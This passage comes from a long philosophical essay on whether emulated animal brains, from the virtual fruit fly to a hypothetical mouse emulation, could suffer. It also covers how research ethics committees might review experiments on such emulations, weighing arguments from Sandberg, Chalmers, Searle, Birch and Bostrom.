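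The Doom project is the most relevant to research ethics because it includes something like a punishment. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* describes how Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, converted each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the model's light-sensing neurons. The resulting neural activity controls movement and shooting. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. Dopamine neurons of this kind help living flies learn to avoid things such as electric shocks.

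Wormuth himself links the dopamine to damage in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, though some reports describe it as a reward for killing enemies. He warns that there is no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed a test of simple conditioning. As with the random pulses in the Pong experiment, a signal that adjusts connections needn't be unpleasant, even if the simulated neurons are named after cells that matter in a real fly's aversive learning.

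Most of the games are weaker evidence of the map's practical usefulness than Leong (2026) claims in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. Mineault checked the code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations don't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The developer of a fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said that it had practised one song too heavily to manage others, and it hardly used its visual input. Other projects place a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, much as the sphinx did, or change the connectome's weights until the task works. In those cases, the fly's wiring may contribute almost nothing.

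### Should anyone feel uneasy?

Mineault reports that some people found the games disturbing, and that one Reddit user suggested they amounted to torturing the virtual fly. He answers that nobody has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". The map records how many synapses join two neurons but not how strong or fast each one is, and it contains little information about the cells' electrical properties, so developers had to supply these details.

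These facts show that the games aren't evidence of a feeling fly. They don't prove that nothing in the simulation feels, since that also depends on what feeling requires, but there is no positive reason to suspect it. The case for feeling in living flies rests on their biology and flexible behaviour, and these programs lack most of that biology and get much of their behaviour from elsewhere.

In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026), the technology writer Matt Webb agrees that the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient, but he is still uneasy for two reasons. The map came from a living animal, and if people show no respect for that now, they may show none when the map comes from a cat or a human baby. Simulations like these might also be ancestors of software that can feel, though he calls this highly speculative. He thinks it would be absurd to stop the experiments when laboratories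 have used countless millions of real flies, but he would like people to begin practising respect and gratitude in small ways.

Webb's argument is about people's habits, so it could be right even if Mineault is right about the fly. It also depends on a prediction that is hard to test. Many people play violent games without becoming careless about real suffering, and they may find it just as easy to tell a crude fly simulation from a faithful copy of a cat. But they can only do so if developers describe their programs accurately. Calling a simple model an uploaded animal makes it harder to tell the two apart, which people may one day need to do if a more faithful copy turns out to deserve protection.

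### What a mouse would require

The next animals to be mapped are small fish. Janelia is working on a larval zebrafish and an adult *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish, according to Business Standard. Januszewski and Jain also mention research on mice. torre.news' *Scientists complete first-ever 'virtual brain upload'* reports that Eon is already collecting data for a mouse emulation. The article puts the mouse's brain at roughly 70 million neurons, 560 times as many as in Eon's fly.

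The largest detailed map of mouse brain so far covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. An American consortium called MICrONS published it in 2025. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger. Correcting the male fly map took 44 person-years, so at the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a whole mouse brain would take about 18,000. That is too much work to do simply by hiring more people to use the methods that worked for the fly. Mouse neurons are also larger and have more connections, which would add to the work, but better software could greatly reduce it.

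Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In late 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. But the team built the wiring from general data about mouse brains rather than a complete map of one mouse's brain, so the simulation isn't a copy of any particular animal's cortex.

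Even a complete wiring map would leave the hardest part of emulating a mouse brain undone. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of a fly's behaviour. The mammalian cortex depends more on learning, so a mouse emulation would need accurate strengths for individual synapses. Giving every synapse the same strength, as Shiu and colleagues did, would probably lose much of what the mouse had learned. Eon could also rely on decades of research that had identified single fly neurons for turning or feeding, but scientists can recognise few individual neurons from one mouse to another.

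Researchers would therefore have to record activity from many living mice to learn how each type of cell behaves, then check the simulation against recordings they had not used to build it. The MICrONS team made a useful start by recording about 75,000 neurons in its mouse before slicing the tissue. The worm shows how difficult the rest may be. Scientists have had a nearly complete map of its 302 neurons since 1986, yet Shiu and colleagues cite recent work in which the map alone was a poor guide to how activity spreads through them.

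Nobody can confidently estimate when someone will emulate a mouse, because nobody knows how much biological detail the emulation would need. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, many fly neuroscientists thought before Eon's announcement that even a true fly upload was probably decades away. By the essay's estimate, it will still take years of painstaking measurements. Emulating a mouse faithfully should take longer, unless automation speeds up the measurements as much as it has sped up the tracing of neurons.

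## Would a faithful emulation deserve the same protection as the animal?

Suppose someone builds an accurate emulation of a mouse. It learns a maze as quickly as the original did, freezes at the smell of a virtual cat, and avoids places where its virtual body was injured. Animal research committees protect the living mouse because it can suffer. Whether they should also protect the program depends on whether it has experiences like the mouse's and, if it does, whether being software should still make a difference.

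Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why, and that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. On this view, running on silicon is no better a reason than having white fur for giving an emulation less protection than the animal, unless it changes what the emulation can feel or want. Most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

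### Sandberg's principle

Sandberg starts from philosophers' reasons for caring about real animals. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes his summary of "indirect" theories, such as Immanuel Kant's, which treat duties towards animals as duties towards humanity. On such a theory, tormenting an emulated mouse might be wrong because it makes people crueller, even if the mouse feels nothing. For Jeremy Bentham, the capacity to suffer is what counts. Other philosophers, such as Tom Regan, ask whether an animal is the subject of its own life, with desires and goals that make sense to it.

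The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Sentience and Moral Status* that a being must be conscious to have moral status but needn't be able to feel pleasure or suffering. If he is right, an emulated mouse could still deserve moral consideration after a developer deleted its capacity for pain.

Since nobody knows which theory is correct or what an emulation would experience, Sandberg proposes the *principle of assuming the most*, which is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. A committee that would forbid a procedure on a living mouse should normally forbid it on an emulated mouse too.

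His main reason is that withholding virtual painkillers from a program that can feel would leave it in pain, which is much worse than wasting a little effort by giving them to a program that feels nothing. The principle also lets laboratories use the rules they already follow for animals instead of waiting for philosophers to agree. And it discourages scientists from dismissing an emulation as "just a simulation", a habit that spares them work and conflict and so gives them a motive not to reconsider whether the emulation matters morally.

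The principle is a default that evidence can override. For example, nobody has to treat an emulated mouse as a normal mouse if it doesn't respond to sensory input at all. Sandberg also leaves open whether an important human interest could justify hurting an emulation, as many people think it can justify hurting a mouse.

In MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, Michael Cook agrees that the principle follows from the idea that any being that can suffer deserves protection. But he finds rights for software absurd, and concludes too quickly that something must be wrong with that idea. Protecting software sounds absurd because the software we know can't suffer, and an ethics based on suffering doesn't protect it. If a program were in agony, helping it would not be absurd. Cook needs an argument that emulations could never feel, but he only bets that the dilemmas will never arise.

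### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Functionalism* is the view that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do, including how they affect one another, and not on what they are made of. If it is true, a sufficiently accurate emulation of a mouse has the mouse's experiences. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a version of it by imagining a surgeon who replaces a woman's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron did. The argument runs as follows:

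1. Suppose that the all-silicon brain at the end has no experiences.
2. Every chip passes on the same signals as the neuron it replaced, so the woman talks and reasons in the same way throughout. She still says that a sunset looks bright red.
3. Her experience must therefore either vanish when one particular chip goes in, or fade gradually.
4. It is implausible that a single neuron among billions makes the difference between full experience and none.
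5. If her experience fades, then at some stage she sees only a faint pink while sincerely judging that she sees bright red. She is rational and attentive, yet completely wrong about her own experience, which is also implausible.
6. The all-silicon brain therefore probably does have experiences.

Chalmers offers a companion argument that the experiences would also be of the same kind. Suppose the surgeon installs a switch between a patch of neurons and its silicon copy. If the silicon produced blue where the neurons produced red, the woman's experience would change every time he flicked the switch, but she would notice nothing, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe.

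The fifth step of the replacement argument is the weakest. The chips guarantee that the woman will say "bright red" whether or not her experience has faded, so her words are no evidence that it hasn't. The argument depends on the intuition that a rational person couldn't be so mistaken about her own experience, but nobody has ever observed such a case. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, thinks this intuition loses much of its force if the boundary of consciousness is vague and conscious brain activity works as a whole. The intuition is also weaker for a mouse, which probably makes no judgements about its own experience, so its pain could fade without leaving it with a false belief. But it would be strange if replacing neurons greatly changed the experience of mice without affecting that of people.

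Someone who accepts the conclusion may still doubt that it applies to software. Chalmers's claim covers only systems that share the brain's organisation in fine enough detail, and Mogensen points out that the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have that organisation. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) discusses the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might have to reproduce processes inside each cell as well as its spikes. Software also differs from the chips in the story, which are physical objects that act directly on one another. An ordinary computer stores neurons as numbers and updates them with a limited number of processors.

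### Simulating a brain and producing a mind

Chomanski also quotes a more direct argument from Tyler Bancroft. Brain cells are physical systems, mathematics can represent them to any level of precision, and computers can solve the equations. Bancroft concludes that people must consider the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious. The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain, but denied that this would be enough to produce a mind. His reasoning, which he first set out in 1980, was roughly this:

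1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols according to their form.
2. Following such rules isn't enough to give the symbols meaning or to create any other mental state.
3. Brains produce minds through their biological powers.
4. A computer could therefore have a mind only if the machine itself had equivalent powers, and running a program doesn't supply them.

Searle said that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. He also imagined something very close to an emulation, in which a man operates the valves in a network of water pipes, and each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The network gives the right answers in Chinese, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese.

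A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, and a simulated chess player can beat a real one. Searle's storm comparison assumes that feeling is more like wetness than like addition, which is the point he needs to prove. The water-pipe example doesn't prove it either, because no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese. Searle's third premise is also incomplete. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that Searle loudly asserts the brain's special powers without explaining them.

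The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that those powers might lie in the processes that keep a brain alive. He argues that a living brain has no sharp line between what the tissue does and what it is, because neurons constantly use energy, repair themselves and respond to the chemistry around them. He also shares the view, described earlier, that feelings come from regulating a body. If experience depends on these living processes, a program with no metabolism and no life to preserve probably has no experience.

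Seth's view gives biology a definite role in consciousness, but the evidence for it is indirect. Every being we know to be conscious is alive, but each also has a complex nervous system, so observation alone can't show which matters. A developer could give the emulated mouse a simulated metabolism and end the run if its virtual body starved. Seth would reply that a simulated metabolism burns no energy for the mouse, just as Searle's simulated storm makes nothing wet. Even an organoid that does nothing recognisable has living processes that a perfect mouse emulation lacks, so someone who finds Seth persuasive should worry more about tissue and less about software.

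Integrated information theory has the most definite implications for computers. It equates consciousness with integration between a system's physical parts. In an ordinary computer, each transistor directly influences only a few others, so the machine divides into many small pieces with hardly any integration. Loading a different program doesn't change this, so under the theory a computer running a perfect emulation of a mouse would have almost no consciousness, just like one running a spreadsheet. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and his colleagues illustrated this with a network of four units and a small computer that reproduced its behaviour exactly. By the theory's measure, only the network was a single whole.

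This conclusion applies to the hardware, so the same emulation might be conscious on a chip with physical parts connected like neurons. A supporter could allow a painful experiment on an ordinary server and forbid it on the chip, even though the virtual mouse would squeal in both cases. Under Sandberg's principle, the emulation would get the same protection on either machine.

The premise that integration is what makes a system conscious is more open to doubt than the calculation. Supporters derive that premise from what they take to be obvious features of all experience, but many scientists reject the derivation. The premise also implies that a huge grid of simple logic gates could be more conscious than a person, even if the grid did nothing useful. For these reasons, and because its experimental record is mixed, the theory should not by itself decide how emulations are treated.

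In a 2026 review of recent books on consciousness, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe the methods for studying it as dubious and the theories as "intimidatingly various". Nobody can therefore be sure that a faithful mouse emulation would feel anything. But each argument that it wouldn't needs a premise that its supporters haven't established, so it would be reckless to treat the chance as negligible.

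### How Birch's test differs

In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI. He mentions OpenWorm, a project to emulate a nematode worm in software, and imagines that its success might lead to an "OpenFly" and an "OpenMouse". A mouse's brain produces sentience, so he thinks people should take seriously the possibility that a program performing the same computations would also be sentient.

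*The Edge of Sentience* explains why an emulation's behaviour would be better evidence of sentience than a chatbot's. A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it can produce similar descriptions without having feelings. Birch calls this the "gaming problem". An emulated mouse would recoil from injury because its builders had copied the mechanisms that make a mouse recoil. This advantage would disappear if the builders trained its body to imitate recordings of real animals, as some developers of virtual flies did.

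The book also proposes a "run-ahead principle", under which regulation should be stricter than current technology alone would justify if credible future developments carry greater risks. A government that followed it would make rules for mouse emulations while laboratories were still working on fly emulations.

Sandberg's principle is to assume that an emulation could have any mental property the original animal has, until evidence shows otherwise. Birch asks whether the emulation itself is a sentience candidate. If it is, people owe it proportionate precautions, which may be weaker than the animal's protections. The table applies both approaches to accurate emulations of whole animals.

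| Emulated animal | Sandberg's principle | Birch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | Treat it as a worm, which at present means almost no restrictions | At most an investigation priority, like the living worm |
| Fruit fly | Treat it as a fly, so the result depends on what flies deserve | A sentience candidate, because adult insects are candidates and some reasonable theories would extend this to the copy |
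| Mouse | Apply the rules for laboratory mice | A sentience candidate that needs substantial precautions, though not necessarily the same ones |

An accurate copy of a worm would show very little about whether the copy feels anything. *The Conscious Nematode* discusses an argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, who notes that worms have nerve cells for detecting harm, make trade-offs between motives and learn associations. If one assumes that worms aren't conscious, these traits can't be reliable signs of consciousness. An emulated worm with the same traits would be a good copy, but it wouldn't settle whether they indicate consciousness.

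Sandberg's wording is ambiguous when applied to the fly. Treating a copy "correspondingly" could mean treating it as laboratories now treat the original. The emulated fly would then get no legal protection, and any mistake people make about flies would carry over to the software. The word could also mean treating the copy as flies deserve to be treated, which a committee would first have to decide. Birch's test handles this case better because it doesn't use current practice as its standard.

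The two approaches nearly agree about the mouse. According to *The edge of sentience in animals*, a blog post on Birch's book, only one scientific position he takes seriously would rule out feeling in mice, because it limits feeling to primates. So nearly all the doubt about whether an emulated mouse feels comes from its being software. With an emulated fly, there is also doubt about whether insects feel.

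### Could caution cost more animals than it saves?

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a drug for nerve pain and can use either 100 live mice or 100 runs of an emulation. If the ethics committee counts each emulated mouse as equal to a live one, using the software has no moral advantage. The laboratory may then choose the live mice because it trusts those results more, even though scientists have very good evidence that mice suffer and much weaker evidence that the emulation does.

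If the committee thinks there is a 20% chance that the emulation feels pain as a mouse does, 500 runs would carry the same expected harm as hurting 100 mice. Nobody can justify a figure as exact as 20%, but at any figure well below 100%, one run carries less expected harm than the same experiment on one mouse. That advantage could disappear quickly, because a laboratory can easily run a program thousands of times.

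The best solution is to use Sandberg's principle when deciding how carefully to treat an emulation, but not when choosing between an emulation and a live animal. The team would give its emulated mice painkillers whenever the study allowed, as if they could certainly suffer. But when it compared the plan to use emulated mice with the plan to use live ones, it would take account of the doubt about whether emulations can suffer. This fits Sandberg's reasons for the principle, since caution about software should not lead a committee to cause suffering that is more certain in live animals.

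Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest not creating AIs whose moral status is unclear. That would rule out an accurate mouse emulation, which seems too strict if laboratories would otherwise go on using millions of mice. Their advice is more persuasive for emulations that replace no animal experiment, such as a virtual pet sold for entertainment.

Sandberg's principle may also block fewer experiments than it appears to. Researchers could in theory stop the output of an emulation's pain system completely, without the side effects of a drug. They could then study how an emulated mouse remembers a maze with its pain switched off. This would require knowing every part of the brain that contributes to suffering, and it wouldn't help with studies of pain itself. MercatorNet describes a hypothetical emulated hamster that lets drug developers measure nausea and discomfort, and says it would be useful only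 as long as it could suffer. That is a little too strong, since a program might predict the signs of nausea without feeling sick. But the more closely an emulation reproduces whatever makes a hamster feel sick, the harder it is to be confident that the emulation doesn't feel sick too.

### Partial and damaged copies

The first mouse emulations will probably contain mistakes. If a developer omits the brainstem, or a scan misses a tenth of the synapses, a committee will have to decide which mental properties to assume. Under Sandberg's principle, researchers can discount a property when they have evidence that it is missing, but the principle doesn't specify how much of a mouse's brain an emulation must reproduce for the comparison to apply.

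A simulation's appearance is a poor guide to how much protection it deserves. In 2003 the biophysicist Rodney Cotterill described CyberChild, a simulated infant that he built to study consciousness. It had many brain regions connected in a complicated network, but only 21 neurons in each region. Its name doesn't make it an emulation of a child, so the principle would not give it a baby's protection. This leaves open what such a network is owed, if anything.

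Assuming "the most" can also underestimate how much a damaged emulation suffers. A healthy mouse is in pain only some of the time. If an error weakened the connections that normally quieten its pain system, the emulation might be in pain from the moment it started, which would be worse than anything the original had experienced. The emulation's body could also cause problems. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a disagreement about whether an emulation needs a copy of its original body or could adapt to a generic one. Brains tune learned movements to limbs of a particular size and weight, so a mouse emulation in the wrong body might be clumsy for a while, or it might never adapt.

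Birch's approach is more useful here because it doesn't require a complete original to compare with. A committee could ask whether the program includes the structures that a reasonable theory links to feeling, as it would for an assembloid. Researchers should also compare the emulation's activity with recordings of living mice in pain, and pause the run if they find a match they didn't intend. If a whole-brain emulation has known errors, it should get at least the protection a living mouse gets, with extra monitoring for kinds of distress that a healthy mouse wouldn't have.

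Damaged human emulations would raise a harder problem. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's concern that researchers could end up with many emulated "patients" that need expensive computing, have no realistic hope of a cure and contribute nothing more to the research. He argues that if it would be wrong to let a person in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Researchers can avoid much of this by testing their methods on animals first, but then the early failures would be damaged animal emulations.

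### Why good intentions are not enough

An emulation would be unusually easy to harm, even if everyone agreed that it deserved protection. Chomanski calls one being extremely vulnerable to another if it can get something it needs to flourish only from the other, who is free to withhold it. An emulated mouse depends on whoever controls its computer to keep the machine running, provide a tolerable virtual environment and keep its code free of harmful changes. Its vulnerability would be less extreme if several independent people could provide what it needed, or if rules limited what its keeper could do.

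He then imagines a city whose stray kittens and puppies will die before they can feel anything good or bad, unless a genie places them with families. If the people there always acted justly, the genie should clearly go ahead. If they enjoyed causing pain, it would be wrong to save the animals for such a life. The animals are equally helpless in both cases, so their helplessness can't make the genie's choice wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on how people are likely to use their power over the animals.

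Real people, including scientists who build emulations, are somewhere in between. Chomanski concludes that whether scientists may create such vulnerable beings depends largely on institutions that give people selfish reasons to treat the emulations well. A researcher's own restraint isn't enough, because she may not know what harms the emulation, and her interests may conflict with its welfare. The people who write and enforce the rules have the same weaknesses.

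This makes him doubt the usual solutions. He finds little solid evidence that institutional review boards protect research subjects, and he warns that lawmakers might exclude emulated mice from the US Animal Welfare Act, as they did laboratory mice. He suggests that emulated people could earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, but an emulated mouse could not. He would therefore let other people sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages, which would give strangers a financial reason to look for abuse. He admits that this would also give them a reason to want abuse to happen, and suggests that the developers' insurers might help prevent that.

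Chomanski's general argument is convincing, but his case against committees is weaker. The studies he cites concern boards that review research on people, and the lack of a good measure of the boards' success doesn't show that they fail. There is also no evidence yet about lawsuits on behalf of emulations. Lawmakers would have to define abuse before anyone could sue for it, and the plaintiff would have to find out what had happened on a private server. A lawsuit also normally begins after the harm, whereas a committee can review the plan before anyone runs the emulation.

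## How would an experiment on an emulated brain be reviewed?

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a new drug for nerve pain. It could damage a nerve in each of 40 mice and measure their reactions to touch over the next ten days. If an accurate emulation of a mouse existed, the laboratory could instead run the same experiment on it 10,000 times. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, calls such an emulation "the ideal lab animal" and says that scientists need "virtual lab animal ethics".

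The obvious starting point is the 3Rs and harm–benefit analysis, which committees already apply to experiments on mice. Much of this would carry over to emulated brains, but some of it depends on facts about animals that don't hold for software. An emulation, unlike a living mouse, could be copied, paused or returned to an earlier state.

### Replacement uses animals first

The software study formally replaces 40 animals, because an emulated mouse isn't an animal. As with an organoid, the replacement removes the harm only if the substitute can't feel.

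Developing simulations accurate enough for virtual experiments will probably also require tests on laboratory animals, according to Sandberg in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* He expects researchers to begin with simple animals such as pond snails and fruit flies before moving on to mice, Inverse reports.

The mouse stage could use many animals. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that no current or easily foreseeable technology could record all of a mouse's neurons at once, except perhaps a speculative one called neural dust. Deep tissue scatters and absorbs too much light for a microscope to image individual cells throughout the brain. Researchers would therefore have to record from many living mice and predict the rest from the neurons' structure and molecules.

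If building an emulation took 5,000 mice (an invented figure) and using it saved 40 mice per study, it would take 125 studies to make up for them. The mice would die before anyone knew whether those studies would happen, so a committee reviewing the building of an emulation should ask whether other laboratories will be able to use it. A committee reviewing a later pain study can ignore those 5,000 mice, because refusing the study would not bring them back, but it should count any new mice the team needs to check its results.

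### Reduction when runs are nearly free

Mice cost money and take up space and staff time, which discourages laboratories from using too many, but running an emulated brain costs little more than electricity. Researchers will start runs to find bugs, choose settings or just see what happens, and a committee that counted only the runs in the final paper would miss most of them.

The early, faulty versions might also suffer most. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists deliberately engineered to have mental impairments. He adds that the machines would have no representative on any ethics committee. His comparison is a good reason to count the test runs, though it applies less to an emulation that works as well as a healthy mouse.

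Most of the 10,000 runs in the pain study would also teach the laboratory very little. Suppose that the drug's effect varies between mice with a variance of 1, and that repeated tests on the same mouse vary by the same amount. The variance of the average result, a measure of how uncertain it is, would then be:

```
40 mice, one test each:          (1 + 1) / 40     = 0.05
One emulated mouse, 100 runs:    1 + 1/100        = 1.01
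One emulated mouse, 10,000 runs: 1 + 1/10,000     = 1.0001
```

All the runs come from one mouse, so repeating them measures the drug's effect on that mouse more precisely but doesn't show how other mice differ. The last 9,900 runs reduce the uncertainty by less than 1%. The laboratory could match the 40 live mice with emulations of 21 different mice, each run 20 times, for a total of 420 runs. Reduction therefore still makes sense for software, but the committee has to ask how many different animals the runs represent.

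Because an emulation is software, researchers can start two runs from the same saved state and give the drug in only one, so the two virtual mice have identical histories up to that moment. This exact matching is impossible with live animals, and it should reduce the number of runs the team needs.

### Refinement and what it can spoil

Sandberg suggests in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulation could be given virtual painkillers or built without a pain system. Either would suit a study of memory, but in the pain study it might remove what the laboratory wants to measure.

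The team may not need to emulate the whole experience of pain, however. If the question is whether the drug reduces signals in the spinal cord, the researchers could emulate the cord without the brain. If the question is whether the drug makes pain less unpleasant, they would have to include whatever makes it unpleasant. A committee can ask which of these questions the study is meant to answer.

Savulescu, in *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals*, considers it wrong, other things being equal, to remove an existing animal's ability to feel pain. He assumes that the animal would have a worse life, for instance because it would injure itself. This reason is weak for an emulated mouse because its keeper can repair its virtual body at once.

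An experiment can harm an emulation without causing it pain. Savulescu discusses a list of laboratory animals' basic needs by the ethicists Beauchamp and DeGrazia, which includes stimulation, rest, room to move and, for social species, company. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* includes "a blindingly monotonous environment" among Sandberg's worries. An emulated mouse might need a companion if it is run for months, though not if it is run for ten seconds. If the companion is also an emulation, the number of subjects doubles.

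Saved states could spare the mouse some harm. The team could damage the virtual nerve once, under virtual anaesthetic, and start every run from the saved result. This would avoid 9,999 operations, but the mouse would still be injured in every run. Restoring it to its earlier state afterwards would erase its memory of the pain, but it would still have suffered, just as a patient who wakes during surgery has suffered even if a drug makes her forget it.

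If an emulated mouse brain ran much faster than a real one, staff could not watch for signs of distress, so the program would have to detect them and pause. Ars Technica mentions that software brains could run a million times faster than ours. Even at a thousand times normal speed, a technician who looked away for one minute would miss nearly 17 hours of the mouse's life.

It is also unclear how to measure the length of the harm. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the length of a good or bad experience should be measured by the clock or as the subject experiences it. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, raises the possibility that digital minds could experience much more subjective time than passes on the clock. Simulated time is the better default for a committee. If the committee used clock time, a laboratory could make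 the measured harm a thousand times smaller by buying a faster computer, even though the virtual mouse would go through the same ten days.

### Ten thousand runs or forty mice?

The committee can now compare the two studies. Let *p* be the chance that the emulation is sentient, and suppose that, if it is, each run is as bad as what one live mouse goes through. The doubt about whether live mice feel is small enough to ignore. The expected harm of the software study is then 10,000*p* mouse-equivalents, against 40 for the live study. The software study is worse if

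```
10,000p > 40,   so   p > 0.004   (0.4%)
```

Even someone who is 99% sure that the emulation feels nothing should therefore expect the software study to do more harm, equivalent to using 100 mice. If the team also needed ten live mice to check its results, the threshold would fall to 0.3%.

This result depends heavily on assuming that a run is as bad as a live mouse's ten days. More generally, the expected harm is *p* × *N* × *d* × *s*, where *N* is the number of runs, *d* is the length of each run as a fraction of ten days, and *s* is the strength of the pain as a fraction of what the live mice feel.

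| Software study | Harm if the emulation is sentient, in mouse-equivalents | Worse than 40 mice if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 full-length runs | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 runs of one day each | 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 one-day runs with half the pain | 500 | 8% |
| 420 full-length runs | 420 | 9.5% |
| 420 one-day runs with half the pain | 21 | Never |
| 10,000 identical runs, if they add up to only one experience | 1 | Never |

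Nobody can give the committee a reliable value for *p*, but it can find the threshold and ask whether its members are confident that *p* is lower. If the threshold is 0.4%, they shouldn't be, because no argument against feeling in emulations is strong enough to justify that confidence. The committee doesn't need to answer this question for the fifth study, which would do less harm than the live experiment even if the emulation certainly felt pain. A team that cut the number, length and strength of its runs would therefore have a much better case than one that merely insisted that software can't suffer.

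The figure for weaker pain is the least reliable, because it assumes that pain half as strong is half as bad. Many people would accept several mild headaches to avoid one severe one, even if the mild ones added up to more on this scale. A committee could leave *s* out of the sum and set a separate limit on the worst pain in any run.

The runs use the same program, so probably either all of them involve feeling or none do. At *p* = 1%, the average therefore combines a 99% chance that the study harms nobody with a 1% chance that it does as much harm as an experiment on 10,000 mice. So a cautious committee might approve the runs in batches and ask the team to look for signs of distress before each new batch.

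### The benefit side

Savulescu warns that weighing animal interests against human ones leaves room for "a great fudge", in which someone exaggerates the benefit to people or understates the harm to animals. Emulations make it especially tempting to do both. A team might claim that its program is accurate enough to predict how a drug works in mice but too inaccurate to feel anything.

Both claims could be true, for instance if feeling depends on details inside living cells that hardly affect behaviour. But if the team relies on errors in its program to show that the program can't feel, it should explain why the same errors don't ruin its results. Sandberg told Ars Technica that internal electrical activity unlike a real animal's would suggest that a simulation is not close to the original. Such a mismatch would also be a reason to distrust the simulation's predictions about a painkiller.

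Adding up harms can also mislead when a procedure would breach the European limit on severe, lasting pain. If a committee would forbid a procedure on one live mouse however useful the results, it should not allow the procedure on the emulation just because multiplying the harm by a small *p* gives a small number. The sum is useful only for choosing between studies that respect the limit.

### Do identical runs add suffering?

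If researchers run the same program twice, with the same inputs and no random element, both runs go through the same states. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). If Unification is true, 10,000 identical runs contain no more pain than one.

Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no suffering-based objection to making the copy. He finds it implausible that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere. The universe may be infinite, in which case chance has almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody on Earth could then cause any pain that didn't already exist.

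He also argues that counting identical experiences only once would undermine how we learn about the world. Scientists measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1 degrees. The reading of 2.7 is good evidence because many more observers have that experience when it is correct. But if identical experiences count only once, both readings are about equally common, and the measurement no longer supports either temperature.

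An earlier paper by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff supports the opposite view. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. A surgeon swaps matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side without having moved at any moment, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that two streams of experience could have continued throughout, one at each end of the table. This seems right, because Zuboff's story is about which brain is you and doesn't show that there was only one pain.

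Bostrom's argument from an infinite universe is easier to dispute. In a 2008 email discussion of the paper, a contributor named Bruno called it "wishful thinking", since a conclusion can be bad for ethics and still be true. He suggested that ethics still matters even if every experience occurs, because some histories are much more common than others. But if it is wrong to make a painful history more common, it is also wrong to start more runs of it, so a committee that adopted his view would reach much the same count as one that adopted Bostrom's.

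*Functionalism and the Number of Minds* raises a different difficulty. Pairing each part of a system, A, with its twin in an identical system, A*, creates a third system with the same organisation, so functionalism seems to imply that there are three minds. By the same reasoning, ten identical computers would contain 1,023 minds. A functionalist could answer that the third system isn't a real unit, because it would lose that organisation as soon as A and A* received different inputs. That answer is reasonable, but it means someone has to define what makes a system a unit before anyone can count its experiences.

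To work out when one experience becomes two, Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and sliding insulation between the halves. Before the insulation goes in, current could cross from one half to the other if something blocked its path, so the halves work as one computer. Afterwards, each half would run independently if it received different inputs, and he concludes that the second experience begins at this point. He argues that if the insulation is unreliable or covers only part of the machine, the number of identical experiences may not be a whole number.

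A committee can't count experiences just by counting machines, because some real computers do every calculation twice to catch errors. Bostrom's account implies one experience if the two results merge after each tiny step, but two if separate machines run for an hour and compare their results at the end.

Duplication is more plausible overall. Unification also has the odd implication that adding a little random noise to each run of the pain study could turn one experience into 10,000. But the committee rarely needs to settle the dispute. An identical run gives identical results, so it is useful only for checking the hardware, and the committee can limit such checks to a few. If many runs share the same beginning, the team can run that part once, save the state and branch from there. This prevents the extra suffering that repeating it would cause if Duplication is true, and it saves computing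 time either way.

### Pausing, restoring and deleting

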